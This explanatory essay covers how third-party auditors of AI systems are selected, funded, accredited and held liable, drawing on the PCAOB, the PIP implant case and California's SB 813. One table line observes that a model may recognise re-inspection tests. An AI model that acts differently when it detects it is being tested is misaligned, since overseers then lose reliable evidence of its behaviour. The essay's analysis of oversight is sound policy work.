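The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, proposed common rules in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories say that frontier developers must not own or govern the evaluators they let in. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers and accept no reward that depends on their findings, though developers could still pay them an ordinary fee. The signatories also ask each developer to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. That could work a little like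 re-inspection, since a colleague might contradict an evaluator who softened a finding.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, asks whether evaluation staff currently also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or soon might. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the form was still "No". METR's own disclosures seem to have revealed the talks. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks about the past 48 months.

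A job offer can matter more to an evaluator than any fee paid to the evaluator's employer. If the new job would pay an extra $300,000 a year for four years, the evaluator's personal *V* is $1.2 million, and a ban on company money doesn't change that.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would presumably be tempted to treat OpenAI too harshly.

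### Donors have interests too

Philanthropic funding removes the client's fee but makes the evaluator depend on donors. The Redwood researcher who worked with METR comes from an organisation that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). As the title suggests, the funder's next wave of money depends on AI companies going public. An evaluator's report could therefore affect the wealth that pays for its next grant. The link is indirect, and no one has shown that it influenced this investigation, but a hospital that worries about an auditor's fee has reason to worry about this too. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require public disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

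Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI catastrophes. Someone who considers AI extremely dangerous may read ambiguous evidence as alarming. Funding from donors with different views seems the best protection, but most wealthy people interested in AI safety share that worldview, have money in AI companies, or both.

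The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, shows how hard it is to avoid ties to the AI industry. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and is the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026. It works on standards and policy and does not audit companies itself. According to The Decoder, it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

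AVERI said at its launch that the employees, current and former, were below executive level. The funders it named included no frontier developers, but did include Coefficient Giving; Fathom, which promotes laws on independent verification organisations; and AIUC, which sells certification. So AVERI accepts a kind of donation that METR refuses, and some of its funders would gain if more companies had to buy audits. This matters less for a research institute than for an auditor, because nobody relies on AVERI's verdict about a particular model. But its proposals on what auditors should do, including the AI Assurance Levels, should be read with its donors in mind.

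### Who else could choose and pay?

The mildest reform is to keep auditee-pays but ban fees that depend on the result. California's SB 813 does this for the auditors that the state will designate, and Illinois has a similar ban. This ban stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report. But in the toy model the temptation comes from future fees, which the ban doesn't affect. A company can pay the agreed price for a critical report and hire somebody else next year. The ban would also allow free credits if the company supplied them whatever the finding. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* mentions the bill alongside METR's $400,000 in credits, which show how large these benefits can be.

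A levy with randomly assigned auditors is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 makers of medical chatbots each pay $150,000 a year into a fund, for a total of $6 million. Forty audits at $120,000 each cost $4.8 million, and re-inspecting eight of them at $60,000 each costs $480,000, which leaves $720,000 for administration. Re-inspection adds 10% to the audit bill, which seems cheap for a check that catches dishonest auditors. The makers could still lobby together for a smaller levy or gentler auditors, so the people who run the fund need protection from that pressure.

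Tech Policy Press published a plan for a similar pool for general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, and would set requirements for assessors, such as good security of their own and a record of finding flaws. Using a non-profit would reduce the risk that rival companies break competition law by pooling their money.

With public funding, no company pays the auditor. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favoured more federal support for independent audits, because evaluators may be too few, too poorly funded or too dependent on the companies they examine. But a government can cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrasses it or a favoured company. Money for AI testing is also scarce, as the American centre's $10 million shows.

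Insurers have more reason to want accurate results because they pay for some of the harm. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars from dealers and crashes them. The manufacturer doesn't choose the tester, the car or the fee. Insurers could test a medical chatbot in the same way by buying ordinary access to it, but they would need the maker's consent to examine its internal workings. They might require that consent as a condition of cover.

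An insurer cares about claims, however, and not all harm leads to a claim. If patients rarely sue over bad advice, the insurer has little reason to look for it. It may also prefer to keep its findings secret, because competitors could use them to set prices. And a company that sells both insurance and certificates, as AIUC does, may sometimes be tempted to grant a certificate it should refuse in order to gain a customer.

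Customers could also pay for audits. If 200 hospitals contributed $5,000 each, they could buy a $1 million audit. But each hospital would save money by letting the other 199 pay and then reading the report. Rating agencies had a similar problem, and one common explanation for their switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings. Large customers can avoid the problem by making an audit a condition of a contract. The Decoder reports that pressure from business customers and insurers could push developers to get audits even without a law. The developer would usually still choose the auditor, though.

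| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on fees tied to results, as in SB 813 | The company | The company | The auditor softens findings to win next year's work |
| Levy with random assignment | A neutral body, by lot | All companies, through a fund | Too few qualified auditors; industry pressure on the fund |
| Public funding | A government body | Taxpayers | Political pressure; small budgets |
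| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, and customers through premiums | Ignores harms that don't lead to claims; keeps findings private |
| Customers | A group of buyers | The buyers | Everyone waits for someone else to pay |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the company grants access | Donors | Donors' views and investments; fear of losing access |

### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a detailed proposal that combines several of these ideas. Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies.

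Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh keep private auditors in their proposal partly because they doubt that federal agencies can still do the job neutrally. They cite recent Supreme Court decisions that they expect to weaken agencies' independence and expertise. One of these, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that wanted to help a company could try to influence who audited it. Drawing auditors publicly and at random from a published list would make that much harder than letting an official choose them.

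In the toy model, neutral assignment removes most of an auditor's reason to please the client, and accreditation gives the auditor more to lose. Regular re-inspection would also help, since Gujarat's auditors filed false reports for years even though they needed certificates.

The clearinghouse's weakest point is that companies opt in. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, which the factories in Gujarat could not legally do. A member that draws a strict auditor could threaten to leave and stop paying fees, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to please it. Members could commit to five years at a time, which would at least stop them from leaving over a single report. The federal government could also refuse to buy models from companies outside the scheme. Leaving would then cost a developer with large government contracts far more than a bad audit would.

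## Who oversees the certifiers, and who answers for a wrong certificate?

Neutral assignment and a central fund would remove most of an auditor's reason to please the company, but the auditor could still be careless, and so could the people running the fund. Somebody has to check them, and somebody else has to check that checker. This endless series, which philosophers call a regress, seems to imply that nobody can ever trust a certificate, because there is always an unchecked person at the top.

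### Where the chain of checkers can stop

Cost is not the main difficulty. Suppose that laboratories audit 1,000 medical chatbots. An inspector redoes 5% of the audits, a second inspector redoes 5% of the first inspector's work, and so on for ever. If each repeat costs as much as an audit, the total is:

1,000 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + …) = 1,000/0.95 ≈ 1,053 audits

An infinite chain of checkers would therefore add only about 5% to the bill.

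The evidence that higher checkers examine matters much more than how many checkers there are. If a laboratory hides a chatbot's failures and each checker above it only reads the report from the level below, even a hundred checkers will miss the problem. A checker who asks the chatbot new questions can catch it, much as re-measuring the pollution exposed false reports in Gujarat. If that checker is dishonest too, anyone else with access to the same chatbot can show it. The chain of checkers can therefore end with facts that several people can check, and doesn't need a perfectly trustworthy person at the top.

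Where a finding is hard to check in this way, other pressures on the checker have to do more of the work.

| What can catch or deter a bad checker | What it needs | Why it may fail for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-inspection against facts | A frozen copy of the system and money for repeat tests | The model may recognise both sets of tests |
| Lawsuits | A victim who can link the harm to the certificate, and a certifier who can pay | One bad answer may look like bad luck, and many evaluators are small |
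| Loss of licence | Officials who learn of the failure, and other firms to take over the work | Few firms are qualified |
| Public reports | Readers who can spot a weak method | Developers remove details for security or secrecy |
| Rival auditors | Access to the same evidence and a reason to disagree | Rivals may want the same client next year |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an outsider with the power to act | Few people know enough, and some own shares in the company |

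Most of these checks depend on each other. California will be able to suspend an independent verification organisation, for example, but only if a re-inspection, a lawsuit or an insider first reveals its failures.

### How an accreditor examines a certifier

In most industries, accreditors do the routine work of overseeing certifiers. They follow a set of international standards. A firm that wants accreditation to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, goes through roughly these steps:

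1. The firm sets itself up to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It must control threats to its impartiality, use competent auditors and have someone other than the auditors decide whether to grant each certificate.
2. It also has to meet ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI, such as what audit teams need to know about the technology.
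3. It applies to an accreditor, which must itself follow ISO/IEC 17011. The accreditor reads the firm's procedures, visits its offices, looks through client files and watches its auditors examine a client.
4. People who took no part in that assessment decide whether to accredit the firm, and for what kinds of work.
5. The accreditor returns periodically and must complete a new cycle of assessment at least every five years.

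A firm that wants to certify the chatbot itself would instead follow ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products.

Watching an audit is probably the most useful step, because the accreditor sees the work and not just a record of it. But the auditors know they are being watched, and the samples are small. If a certifier has issued 400 certificates, 20 of them wrong, and the accreditor picks ten files at random, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten are for sound certificates. Even if the accreditor picks a file for a wrong certificate, the paperwork may not show the error.

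Accreditors get most of their income from the certifiers they accredit, so they have the same conflict of interest as certifiers paid by the companies they audit. The EU has reduced this conflict by allowing each member state only one national accreditor, which is not allowed to make a profit. Certifiers normally have to use the accreditor in their own country, so they can't threaten to switch to a more lenient one. In the United States, several accreditors compete.

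Accreditors in turn examine one another through international groups. These peer reviewers understand the work and can spot an accreditor that skips steps, but they are much less likely to notice a weakness they share. If no accreditor knows how to tell a good chatbot test from a bad one, every accreditor will look normal to the others. Reviewers may also go easy on an accreditor that will later review their own organisation. The reviewer watches how the accreditor checks the certifier, so possibly nobody examines the chatbot itself.

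### The Delve allegations

Similarly, accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports on software companies' controls generally have another accounting firm review their work every three years. In 2026 an anonymous writer made allegations that, if true, would mean such reviews had missed a great deal.

The accusations concern Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold AI-powered help with SOC 2 and privacy rules. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer claimed that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes this and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. Several clients have said they are moving to competitors.

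Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since honest auditors use templates too. Made-up evidence would be far more serious. Whether or not the allegations are true, they came from an anonymous post, not from an accreditor or a professional body. Customers couldn't tell from the reports whether anyone had checked the controls.

### From Arthur Andersen to public inspection

Until 2002, the firms that audited American public companies reviewed each other. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, audited the energy company Enron, which hid debts in partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its peer reviewer, Deloitte, had given it a favourable report.

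Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Andersen's end showed auditors that a scandal could destroy them, but it also left only four very large firms, which makes it hard to threaten any of them with closure.

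After scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a non-profit corporation with legal powers to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms, fine them and bar them from the work. A firm must register with the board before it can audit an American public company.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that a compulsory levy on public companies and stockbrokers funds the board. The firms that the board inspects don't fund it. The commission has to approve the levy and the budget every year. The levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

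The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, and read the parts where mistakes seem most likely. The firm answers their criticisms, receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. It can also ask the SEC to review a finding before publication. The board then publishes a report that names the firm but not its clients. Criticisms of quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

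The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an auditor vouching for its safety after too few tests, whether or not it was safe.

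In 2025 inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results:

| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest American firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other American firms with over 100 public clients, outside the global networks | 52% | 18% |
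| American firms with 100 or fewer, outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Because inspectors look for risky audits, these rates are probably higher than the rates for all audits.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence comes from foreign auditors, because some countries let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory and others for a long time did not. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of American-listed companies in the two groups. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures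 more. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both findings are consistent with inspection improving audits.

Firms can also learn to please inspectors without doing better audits. Former PCAOB employees gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in training exams. The leak came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it. An AI auditor who learned which test results an inspector planned to recheck could improve the paperwork for those tests in much the same way.

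George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts the latest figures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the auditors improved or the regulator became more lenient. At the accounting firm EY, deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in one year. Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the four largest firms had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%, rather than 8%. The board also approved the four firms' reports over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to drop findings, but concedes that this is speculation.

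Some evidence counts against the suspicion that American inspectors have become more lenient. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, notes that preliminary findings had already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the current chairman took office. Large American firms outside the global networks improved even more than the Big Four, though they have less political influence. Foreign members of the global networks did slightly worse, which would be unexpected if inspectors had gone easy on everybody. Abroad, inspection findings have been rising since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which reports on a worldwide survey of audit regulators. That could mean that American firms have pulled ahead, or that American inspectors have become more lenient than others.

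A falling failure rate shows improvement only if the inspectors are as strict as before. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. Outsiders will have the same problem with any body that inspects AI auditors, unless someone else can compare its findings with the underlying evidence.

### How secure is the PCAOB?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. SEC Chair Paul Atkins said the board's mission "remains crucial" and that the lower pay suited the ethos of public service.

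Discipline has dropped more sharply than the budget. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 actions over audits in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five afterwards. Audits can't have improved enough in one summer to explain that drop.

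In June 2026 the board proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But the board still has far more money than any AI regulator. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) describes plans to overhaul inspections so that they find faulty audits faster. The SEC has yet to approve the $350m budget.

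### Would a similar board work for AI?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government having the final say over its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Until these exist, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good AI audits are. Their many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which the non-profit might one day oversee. Not all of them endorse every recommendation, but it is somewhat reassuring that people in the business are asking for supervision.

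Under the PCAOB, unlike the voluntary clearinghouse described earlier, companies can't avoid the levy by leaving, and auditors that refuse inspection can't work in the market. A board for frontier AI would have so few audits to oversee that it could inspect them all, which would avoid the risk of an unrepresentative sample.

The cost per inspected audit would be high, though. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, or roughly $510,000 for each audit it inspected. (That overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also pays for standards and enforcement.) Inspecting AI auditors as thoroughly could therefore cost about as much as an entire AI audit at the lowest assurance level.

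The lack of agreed standards is a more serious obstacle. PCAOB inspectors check audits against detailed rules about what evidence an auditor needs. AI audits have no equivalent rules, so early inspectors would mostly be comparing one expert's judgement with another's. They could still check basic matters, such as whether the auditor tested the version named in the report.

The PCAOB's recent history also shows that a levy doesn't protect a board from politicians who control its budget and appoint its members. An AI board would be at least as exposed, because the companies paying its levy would be few, rich and close to the government. Fixing the board's funding for several years at a time would slow retaliation, but would also make it harder for a government to rein in a board that was doing a bad job.

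### The PIP breast implants

When oversight fails, victims may turn to the courts. The best-known case involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For most of the 2000s, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

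The implants carried the CE mark. The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as PIP's notified body, had examined the design, approved the quality system and monitored it. Its auditors made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone from them. In that time TÜV Rheinland never had any implants tested or inspected PIP's business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

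PIP went bankrupt, and its founder was convicted of fraud. Women therefore sued the certifier for compensation, but it replied that PIP had deceived it too. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and asked for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court referred her case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the medical device law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take whatever steps were necessary. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages from them.

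This rule could reward certifiers for reviewing less paperwork, because they would come across fewer warning signs. EU law has since partly addressed this by requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the appeal decision in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found the company negligent in 2021. Women with implants covered by the same certificate could therefore win in one country and lose in another, and some waited more than a decade.

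An AI company could cheat in much the same way. The medical chatbot's maker could submit an expensive, careful model to the certifier and then serve most patients with a cheaper one. The certifier might never notice unless it checked the company's bills for computing power, which would be the equivalent of PIP's silicone purchases.

### What would a patient have to prove?

Suppose a certified chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a child is badly hurt. The simplest claim is against the maker. From December 9, 2026, revised EU rules on product liability will treat software as a product, so people injured by a defect won't have to prove the maker was careless. A claim against the certifier matters most if the maker is bankrupt, as PIP was, or beyond the reach of the courts.

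Rules on negligence differ between countries, but the family would usually have to prove something like this:

1. The certifier owed a duty of care to patients, and not only to the company that hired it.
2. The certifier did less than a reasonably careful certifier would have done.
3. Careful work would have revealed the fault.
4. The certifier would then have refused or withdrawn the certificate, and this would have kept the chatbot away from the child or led the maker to fix it.
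5. The wrong dose caused the injury.

Courts have sometimes found that a certifier owed a duty of care to someone whose only link to it was a mark on a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and a Californian appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. American courts are much more protective of auditors when the people suing were not their clients and lost only money. They fear that one mistake in a set of accounts could make an auditor liable to every investor who read the accounts.

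For rare faults, the third point may be the hardest. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion *p* of conversations, and a careful certifier would have run *n* independent test conversations. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In a civil case the family generally has to show that this was more likely than not:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* > 0.5

For small *p*, *n* × *p* must therefore be greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. If a careful certifier would have run 3,000 conversations, the fault must appear in more than about one in 4,300 conversations.

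If it appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 would have had only a 26% chance of revealing it, so the family would probably lose even if the certifier had done no testing. If the family could show that a careful certifier would have tested 30,000 conversations, the chance would be 95% and the claim would be strong. The case could therefore depend on how many tests the relevant standard requires. A clear minimum would help victims as well as honest certifiers, who would know how much testing was enough.

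A certifier that ignored a specific warning, such as a pharmacist's report, would be easier to sue. Evidence is also a problem, because the chatbot's maker may have replaced the faulty version weeks before anybody complained, whereas doctors could analyse a PIP implant after removing it. The family would need the conversation, the version number and the certifier's test records.

Making certifiers pay damages more often would give them a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they could pay. In 2017 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million. A large testing company can survive such an order while it appeals. A laboratory with six researchers would close, and the victims would get little unless it had good insurance. If insurers refused to cover AI certification, or charged more than the work brought in,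 careful firms might leave the market first, because they have the most to lose.

### Should a certificate protect the developer?

In March 2025, a version of California's SB 813 proposed making it harder to win lawsuits against AI developers certified by private bodies that the state attorney general would designate. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The law that California passed in 2026 contains no such shield.

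| Version | What an audit or certificate does in court |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 version | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except over intentional misconduct |
| After amendment in 2025 | Makes the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim produces evidence to the contrary |
| As enacted, 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence, but doesn't decide the case |

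Supporters argued that technology changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. A legal shield gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, which a badge alone may not. It also offers certainty. A developer that has done everything the experts asked can reasonably object if a jury decides with hindsight that it should have done something else.

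The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) set out the case against the March 2025 version. The committee's staff agreed that independent evaluation was a good aim, but thought the trust it earned might be enough of a reward for developers. They warned that a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers once it had a certificate. The shield also covered businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue for negligence.

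Oversight in that version was weak too. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. The attorney general couldn't have changed their plans, and the worst penalty for a bad certifier would have been losing its designation. The committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Technology trade groups also opposed the bill, partly because it kept industry out of the certifying bodies.

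The effect on a developer's behaviour depends on how much compensation victims could still recover. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra monitoring of a medical chatbot would cost its maker $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm to patients.

| Rule | Share of harm the maker would pay for | Damages that monitoring avoids | Does monitoring pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full shield | 0% | $0 | No |
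| Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $1.5 million | No |
| Audit is relevant evidence | 70% | $3.5 million | Yes |

Monitoring is worthwhile once the maker expects to bear more than 40% of the harm. The amended bill let victims overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, so the maker's actual share under that version might have been above 40%.

The example leaves out what the certifier requires. A strict certifier could insist on the monitoring, and a shield might attract makers who would otherwise never have applied. Patients could then be safer with a shield than without one. With a lax certifier, they would lose both the monitoring and their compensation. A full shield therefore makes sense only if the state is confident that it can find and remove bad certifiers, and California's legislators doubted that it could.

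Brundage and colleagues recommend a different, narrower protection for people who audit or research AI safety in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection should not leave a gap in which nobody is liable. This seems easier to defend, since a tester who fears being sued for probing a chatbot may not probe it. But a legislature would have to word the protection carefully so that it didn't also cover a certifier who missed an obvious fault.

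The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original shield, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards. The enacted law largely adopts their view. According to the text CalMatters reproduces, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The wording isn't limited to state-designated auditors, so a developer could also rely on another firm's audit if it followed such a standard.

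This rule still rewards developers for good audits, since a thorough report should help persuade a jury. It also gives the injured person's lawyers a reason to ask how many conversations the auditor tested, which version it used and what it left out. If the court allows those questions, it becomes another check on the auditor, but only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue.
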